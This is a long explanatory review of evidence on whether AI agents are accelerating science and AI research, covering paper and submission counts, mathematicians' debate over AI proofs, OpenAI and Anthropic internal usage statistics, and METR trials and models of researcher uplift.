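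METR offers several possible reasons for the differences between areas. One is that people have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing them. Agents may also be better at some kinds of problem, or the discoveries may exist but remain private. A company gains publicity from a proof, but a faster way to train models is worth more if competitors don't know about it. The public record is therefore least reliable for discoveries that would speed up AI itself.

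The study has other weaknesses. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain. The study also covers only fields where people can count discoveries or measure progress with a single number. That leaves out most of physics, chemistry and biology, so even a flawless study of these fields could not settle whether science as a whole has sped up.

### More papers

Papers allow a broader comparison because every field publishes them. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand examined nearly all the papers from the past 20 years on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them. Brand used the papers' titles, authors and abstracts, and the full text of about 70,000.

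He found little sign of an acceleration up to the end of 2025. The number of new papers per year had more than quadrupled in the site's AI category, but in most other fields it had grown only slightly faster than before. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems. More than 40% of the computer science papers he sampled mentioned language models or something closely related, so he suggested that the main effect of language models on academic research so far may be more research about language models.

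Researchers who were already posting papers before 2020 now have their names on more papers each year, mostly because teams have grown. Suppose four researchers who each used to write one paper a year alone now put all four names on every paper. Each of them now has four papers a year, but the group still produces four. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase disappeared.

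He also had GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 proofs to test whether proofs had become more reliable. The model makes mistakes as a referee, but if many authors had checked their work with a similar model before posting it, GPT-5.4 should still have found fewer errors in recent papers. It found slightly more in 2025 papers than in earlier ones, including simple algebra mistakes, so most mathematicians were probably not yet using AI to check their proofs.

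METR found that the monthly number of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January 2026, close to the 2025 average, to 743 in July. Brand's conclusion may therefore have been right about 2025 but out of date within months of its publication.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

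These ratios do not show that AI triples a scientist's output, because ambitious people in well-funded groups probably take up new tools sooner and would publish more anyway. Also, most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than agents.

The same study found drawbacks for science as a whole. AI use was associated with an almost 5% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with each other's work. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so researchers who use it crowd into the same areas. A scientist can gain by moving to a crowded topic even if the field learns less as a result, so it is risky to infer the pace of science from the success of the people who use AI.

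AI-related work is also still a small part of most sciences. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the natural sciences produced about 80,150 AI-related papers in 2025, 26% more than the year before, but these were only 6.8% of all papers in those fields. Even if AI had doubled the value of each one, the total value of the year's papers would have been about 7% higher. Papers that used a chatbot only for writing or programming may be missing from this count.

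Theoretical computer science shows how quickly submissions can rise once agents can do a field's central task. STOC, one of its leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. The organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and had limited each author to five papers to keep the number down. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports similar increases at other conferences, including the machine-learning conference ICLR, where submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

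The organisers do not regard this as a doubling of progress. They write that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them, and they expect many more mediocre papers. The STOC committee's 99 members also have more to read. If three of them read each submission, each member would have about 50 papers, up from about 24 at the old level.

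Much of mathematics is changing in the same way. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed that AI had contributed, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The contribution can be anything from help with the English to the whole proof, and some authors who use AI may not mention it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, set out to check every new paper in two areas of mathematics for a week, and planned to write to authors to remind them of their responsibility to report their methods. The share of papers that disclose AI use shows that it has become normal, but doesn't measure how much more mathematicians now know.

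### The validation bottleneck

An idea adds to knowledge only after someone has found out whether it is right. In July 2026, Google DeepMind interviewed ten of its researchers and engineers. They said agents make it much easier to come up with ideas and search for the best solution, but have had much less effect so far on testing whether ideas are true.

Suppose that researchers in a field propose a ideas a year, that its laboratories can test c of them, and that a share p of the tested ideas turn out to be right. The number of confirmed results per year is then

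p × min(a, c)

If a field can test 100 ideas a year and a tenth of them are right, it gets 10 confirmed results a year. If agents raise the number of new ideas from 200 to 2,000 a year, the field still gets 10 confirmed results, but its backlog of untested ideas grows by 1,900 a year instead of 100. Confirmed results increase only if the field can test more ideas or if a larger share of the ideas it tests are right.

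Many laboratories are already in this position. Google DeepMind notes that scientists struggle to get enough time in facilities for their experiments, and it recommends that governments open more public laboratories to outside researchers who need to test AI predictions. The company sells the tools that produce the ideas, so it has an interest in other people paying to test them. But the shortage is real, and scientists who want to use an agent's ideas cannot avoid it.

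Peer review has a similar limit. Reviewers could once reject some weak papers and grant applications quickly for bad writing, but AI can now make almost any text read well. It can also take an expert to find one invented claim in a long, otherwise sound report. Google DeepMind suggests letting reviewers use agents for objective tasks such as finding errors. STOC has made its submissions public partly so that reviewers can put them into a language model without breaching confidentiality.

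Proof checkers solve part of the problem in mathematics. In the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, and a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. After a checker accepts a proof, mathematicians still have to work out what is new in it and where else they could use it.

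### Solving problems and understanding them

Some mathematicians think that counting solved problems now measures the wrong thing. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. Several thousand people signed the declaration within a week.

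For centuries, solved problems were a good proxy for new ideas in mathematics, because a person could rarely prove a famous conjecture without finding one. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI agent can produce a proof that no person has understood, and if nobody then discusses and simplifies it, the idea in it may never reach anyone. The medallists accept that AI could speed up real mathematical study, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark and fear that a flood of "true/false" answers will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

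They also worry about students. A supervisor often gives a student a problem mainly so that the student learns from working on it. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11 by looking at the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but when his teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them far better than he would have otherwise.

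Gowers (2026) nevertheless refused to sign, and his reply, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, is the most persuasive. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but denies that all mathematicians have the same primary goal. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both kinds of mathematician and does not want to tell a large part of the profession that its motives are wrong. OpenAI has given him free, early access to its models but has never paid him.

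This is a strong objection to the medallists' account of what mathematics is for, but it does less to answer their practical concern. People who mainly want to solve problems have also relied on the understanding gained from earlier proofs, and they may have even more to lose than other mathematicians if agents solve the problems first.

Litt (2026) responds more hopefully to that concern in *A beginning for mathematics*. He expects AI to surpass people at most or all of mathematics soon, but argues that human understanding can still deepen if universities change what they reward. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, puts more of the blame on mathematicians in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that universities have judged people by their publication lists for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for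 becoming good at producing publications.

How much this matters for the pace of science depends on what people need from a result. Someone who has to decide whether a signature scheme is safe can use a working attack at once, even if nobody finds it illuminating. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true gains little until someone has explained the proof, and people can absorb only a limited number of explanations a year. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) therefore proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for new and convincing explanations, much as they have had for new proofs. Similarly, STOC now requires each submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work.

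## What work do agents do inside the companies that build AI?

Outsiders rarely see the research that agents do at OpenAI or Anthropic, but in 2026 both companies began publishing figures on how their staff use agents. Most of these figures are for things that are easy to count, such as lines of code and hours of running time, and are only loosely related to research progress.

### A model that helped to create itself

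An early public account of this work, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), described a new coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its own training run and to compare its behaviour with that of older models. Engineers used it to find bugs in the scaffold and adapt the scaffold to the new model. During the launch, the model added or removed GPUs as the number of users changed.

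In one case, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model completed per user instruction. The model wrote a few simple text-matching rules to estimate how often users had to clarify a request and how often they sounded pleased or annoyed. It then ran the rules on all the session logs and wrote a report. A person could have done this, but perhaps nobody would have bothered because the work is tedious.

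Of the six phases of AI research, these tasks belong to building, running and analysing. OpenAI did not credit the model with inventing a training method or deciding what to train, but according to some headlines, Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar work.

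In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex worked on later versions of the same model. The amount of such work then grew quickly.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures on usage. At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

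Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. The real cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, but the company could have used the same chips for experiments or for customers, so it must consider the agents valuable. Still, spending only measures what goes into research, so an agent that works all afternoon on a hopeless approach adds as much to the figure as one that finds a serious bug.

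OpenAI also compared the total running time of its agents with the total working time of its staff, counting eight hours as a workday for both. Before June 2026 the agents' total was the smaller of the two. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this may sound like three additional researchers for every person. A better comparison is with one agent that never stops. For each workday of someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, such an agent would run for

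(24 × 7) / (8 × 5) = 4.2

agent-workdays. The 3.1 is therefore equivalent to less than one agent per person running day and night, although in practice researchers increasingly run four or more at once for shorter periods. An agent may get much less done in eight hours than a person, for instance if it repeats failed attempts, or much more, because agents are usually faster at the tasks they can do. The figure cannot be converted into a number of researchers without knowing which is more common.

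Individual researchers also differ widely from the average. Among 100 typical OpenAI researchers, the ten heaviest users would together use at least $70,000 worth of AI a day, and the fifty lightest at most about $30,000. If agents' running time is similarly uneven, most researchers have fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of their own.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. Codex use rose as well, but OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown a lot. If compute per researcher doubles and experiments stay the same size, each researcher can run twice as many without agents. Agents may have been necessary to set up and monitor the extra experiments, but the total doesn't separate their effect from that of the added compute. It also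 doesn't show whether the extra experiments were worth running.

### What the agents are for

OpenAI sorted its agents' text by type of work, using Epoch AI's division of research into phases. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training and test runs. High-level planning still made up very little of the text.

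Counting text understates how much planning is done. A decision to abandon a project fits into one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made many of the decisions. Other evidence suggests that agents make few of them. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes the same division of labour but adds that in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas.

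The pattern is similar outside research. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. This division has been changing, however. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that designing and planning code had grown from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use, and adding new features from 14% to 37%. Planning a program's structure is a much smaller decision than choosing which research to fund.

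Some of the most convincing evidence that agents are useful is that researchers now ask their colleagues for less help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for people whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Researchers would probably go back to their colleagues if the agents' answers didn't work, so this decline is better evidence than heavy use of agents, which can bring little benefit. An Anthropic employee regrets the same change there, describing every favour a person asks of Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

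### The research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It also aims to have what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, though Fortune (2026) notes that this was by its own metrics.

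OpenAI's definition of an intern requires a system to handle "well-defined" research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. "Well-defined" means that a person has already turned a vague question into a task, which is often the hard part. "Under human direction" means that the person can correct the agent along the way. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, so a system that finished a third of its three-day tasks, with some help, could arguably qualify. The announcement is therefore compatible with the poor results of agents that had to run whole projects alone.

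OpenAI's data on real requests give a better idea of how independent the agents are. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If s is the share of such tasks that succeeded and h the share of the successes that needed help, then the share that succeeded without help is

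s(1 − h)

and since h was more than 0.5, this is less than half even if every task succeeded. A researcher who handed an agent a day's work and went home could not count on finding it done.

This seems to contradict METR's time horizon measurements, in which the best models of late 2026 complete tasks about a week long without help half the time. OpenAI's figure covers half a year and includes older models, which explains part of the difference. Researchers may also step in when the agent would have recovered alone, and METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most requests at work. Naam found a difference in the same direction between METR's chart and companies' internal data.

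The estimates of human time are also rough. METR (2026) compared a similar AI judge's estimates with 34 by its own staff and found them within a factor of two to three on average, with some larger errors. A task the judge estimates at six hours might take a person anywhere from two to eighteen hours. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. These probably include many of the more open questions, where even an expert would struggle to tell whether the agent had succeeded.

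### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff accepted into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but the company says they also count scripts and experimental code. The rest of the accepted code includes code from other automatic tools and some of Claude's code that the company's records don't identify, so not all of it was written by hand.

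The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which is not quite the same, because output had already begun to climb in 2025.) The two figures are less independent than they look. If engineers had gone on writing as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude had written everything else, Claude's share would be

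7/8 = 87.5%

which is about what Anthropic reports. Both figures mainly reflect the large amount of code that Claude has added.

People at Anthropic have largely stopped typing code, and one employee had written none for about five months. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An agent may use 200 lines where a careful programmer would need 50, and longer code is often harder to maintain. Many staff think that Claude's code was somewhat worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agrees. People also have to review the code, and they can't do that eight times as fast.

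When code takes little effort to produce, people also ask for work that otherwise wouldn't have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes made the service more reliable but didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

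Code output is also rising outside Anthropic. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. This makes Anthropic's eightfold increase easier to believe. But such counts are a poor measure of progress, since hardly anyone would argue that software is now improving fourteen times as fast.

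### Open-ended tasks and a crashing cluster

Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded on 76% of the open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

One of these problems began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed that its fix worked. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

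It was impressive work on a problem where Claude could check each guess almost immediately by seeing whether a job crashed. Finding out why a model reasons badly about chemistry might be just as open-ended, but no single test would settle it. Anthropic picked the example and doesn't say how typical it is.

The 76% is based on another Claude model's judgments of whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. A session doesn't show whether the fix caused a new problem a week later, and the judging model may miss the same errors as the agent. The success rate can also rise without any change in the agent's model, as engineers learn which problems suit Claude and how to describe them. An increase of 50 points is probably too large for this to explain, but having engineers recheck a random sample of sessions some weeks later would be a much stronger test.

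OpenAI's figures can't be used to check Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in, while Anthropic counts it only if the agent needed no correction. The two companies also sort tasks differently, OpenAI by length and Anthropic by how open-ended they are. For example, the crashing cluster would have been in Anthropic's hardest group, although Claude needed only two hours.

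### From helping to leading

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's role in all of its AI research, not only in its coding. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index based on Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI leads the task, meaning it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

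To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The index covers far more of the work than a count of merged code does, including tasks that produce no code. But it relies on Claude at nearly every step, and written records may miss the conversations where people decide what to do.

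An index with a threshold can also rise faster than the underlying change. Suppose people corrected Claude three times during a typical data-cleaning job in February, but only once in August. Claude might then move from collaborating to leading, and the whole category would be added to the 26%. If many categories were just below the threshold in February, a moderate improvement would move them all above it within months.

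Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, tells Fortune that Anthropic's charts show research "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous". The trend is clear, but it is hard to tell from the index how long full autonomy will take, because the last step, from level 4 to level 5, requires people to trust the system enough to stop supervising it. That step may take much longer than the earlier ones.

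### Google, Meta and Chinese developers

Other developers have published much less. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. That is lower than Anthropic's share, but companies count AI-generated code in different ways, and the gap may partly reflect the age and size of Google's codebase. The gains from AlphaEvolve are more informative about AI research because they include time saved in training Gemini, but they don't show how much of the day Google's researchers spend working with agents.

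Comparable figures for Meta and the leading Chinese developers do not seem to be public. The ladder of self-improvement that researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University proposed in September classifies published papers, not work inside companies. In October, Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, wrote that a new report offered "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. It is therefore risky to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic are typical, since companies that use agents less have little reason to advertise it and those that use them more may prefer not to disclose it.

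### Figures from companies with products to sell

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents whose usefulness these figures are meant to show. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex was part of a product launch, and OpenAI later repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a text about customers spending more as they find more value. The companies also choose what to publish and when, so they might never have published a measure that had failed to rise. The Attack Surface, a newsletter whose author interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities about self-improving AI, acknowledges that the industry has a history of overpromising and every incentive to exaggerate, but concludes that it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improvement as hype.

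The companies' general account is believable for two reasons. Both companies published unflattering details, such as the number of tasks that needed human help. Their account also fits the outside tests, in which agents were good at building and running experiments but much less reliable at choosing a direction or recognising a dead end. The companies say people still do most of the work in those two areas. This agreement supports their description of what agents do more than it supports any particular number.

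Companies also have some incentive to understate automation, because reporting a high degree of it may attract regulation or require them to apply stricter safety rules of their own. METR, an independent reviewer, saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low. But METR was more inclined than Anthropic to think that automation had gone far, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

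In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

For its assessment in October, METR had much better access. Anthropic said that it redacted the published version to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether they affected its findings. Even with this access, METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

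## How much faster do researchers work with agents?

Lines of code and agent hours show that people at AI companies use agents heavily, but not how much more they get done. Measuring that would require knowing what the same people would have done in the same week without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead try to estimate the gain by having developers do some tasks without AI, asking people how much faster they work, estimating how long an agent's work would have taken a person, or drawing inferences from the amount of code. Estimates published in 2026 range from almost no gain to a factor of 13. Some of this disagreement comes from measurement error, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "faster".

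### Amdahl's law

Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If agents make a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the uplift is

U = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The part of a job that agents don't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If agents make 80% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 20% + 8% = 28% as long as before, so it is only about 3.6 times faster overall. Making the same 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup to just 4.8, and no speed could raise it above 5, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. If agents instead make 95% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 6.9.

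Anthropic has run into this limit. Once agents began to produce much more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The company has since also given Claude part of the reviewing to try to increase f, which can raise uplift more than a faster coding agent can.

### Work that people do only because it is cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they tend to do more of whatever has become faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document takes an hour. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer finishes 4 documents a day either way, but AI raises the number of code changes from 0.8 to 4 a day.

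With AI, the old day's work would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. Without AI, the new day's work would take 24 hours, an uplift of 3. The increase in value lies somewhere between the two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from about 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24. The general rule is

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

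provided that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. All three figures are correct for the same engineer on the same day, so a survey that just asks people how much faster they are could get any of them.

The gap between the speedup on a task and the benefit to the project is widest when agents make a laborious task almost effortless. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Its staff have had agents diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If such a job would take a week by hand and takes an hour with an agent, the person is 40 times faster at it, but the project may hardly benefit.

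### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

A randomised trial can avoid this problem by fixing the tasks before anyone knows whether AI will be available. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

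Earlier workplace trials counted lines of code or completed changes and found increases of 14% to 51%. Those counts can rise without productivity improving, because AI may write longer code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. METR instead measured how long each task took.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so they worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%.

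This was an unusually hard setting for AI. The developers knew their projects well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The slowdown result is now out of date because the models are several generations old, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because most later estimates of speedup rely on self-reports.

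### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) found that the returning developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, an uplift of about 1.2, while the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

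METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial lost some of the people who expected to benefit most. By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, which one compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made developers less willing to take part.

The trial also lost some of the tasks best suited to AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Holding back such tasks can greatly reduce the measured uplift. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer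 held back the tenth task, the trial would show no uplift.

The remaining tasks were also harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

The possible fixes have drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to take part, but would cost more per hour of work. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the best ones but would be less like their real work. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but few enthusiastic users would agree to that, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Finding people who will work without agents also gets harder as agents become more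 useful.

### Estimates from agent transcripts

Another approach is to use the records agents leave to estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work. Amy Deng of METR did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Deng divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent on the work, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

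The results ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. The person with the highest result averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. METR's trials may have missed much of the benefit of running agents in parallel, because developers in them mostly worked on one task at a time.

Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. The judge's time estimates were usually longer than people's estimates for the same sessions, and staff who rated their own speed gave lower figures than the method produced. The ten-minute windows may also leave out time people spent silently reading an agent's code, which would inflate the ratio further.

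The method also measures uplift on tasks that people would not have done without AI. Deng checked eight of one person's code changes and found that such work made up about 47% of the estimated human time. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with its own estimate from Codex work records, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

Nor do the transcripts cover the rest of the day. Someone who spends four hours coding with an agent at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings, does work that would have taken

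(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5

times as long without AI. This seems to conflict with Amdahl's law, which gives only 1.6 when agents make half of a job four times faster. The difference is in which day the half refers to. Amdahl's law uses the division of time before AI, and the 2.5 uses the division afterwards, when four hours of coding contain four times as much code.

### What eight times as much code implies

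Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before agents. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues that this implies an uplift of more than 2 even if agents helped only with code (Kwa, 2026). He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding took a share β of the researcher's time before AI, code output rises by a factor M and the rest stays the same, then

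U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the model gives an uplift of √8 ≈ 2.83. This result depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, the modeled uplift is above 2 only if β is more than one third, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

The model also assumes that extra code can partly substitute for other work, for example when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking carefully about which one to run. Amdahl's law doesn't allow for this substitution. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each had taken half the time, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output, and nobody would have a use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that the proportions are flexible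 or that much of the new code isn't needed.

Kwa tested how much the answer depends on this flexibility, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The value of σ is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 in the simple model above, and higher when one kind of work can easily replace the other. For each value, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for people to end up with eight times as much code.

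| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes. When code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding, so coding must have sped up enormously to produce eight times as much, and this frees time for everything else. When it is a good substitute, people code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel because of a coincidence. The first correction to the simple formula is proportional to

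−ln M + (ln M)²/2

which is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.4, very close to 8.

This makes the argument robust to one uncertainty, but the estimate still depends on which code agents speed up and how many lines they use. Agents probably speed up routine code more than critical code, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the interval is wide (1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code is about 4.4 times after adjusting for the extra lines, and the estimated uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

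Kwa doubts that wordier code explains so large an increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and AI was already writing most of the code before that rise. This is a good reply to the objection about long-winded code but a weaker one to the objection about useless code, because better agents also make it easier to build things nobody needs.

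The model's most doubtful assumption is that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps their research. Developers in METR's first trial kept using AI tools that slowed them down, although they were free not to. Anthropic's staff have far better tools and more practice, but they too may spend longer on coding because it has become more fun. On the other hand, agents surely help with some work besides code. If they make that work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

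### What people say about their own uplift

Surveys cost little to run and can cover a whole job, including work that leaves no record. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster at their tasks. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents seem to recognize that some of the work they now do quickly is not worth much.

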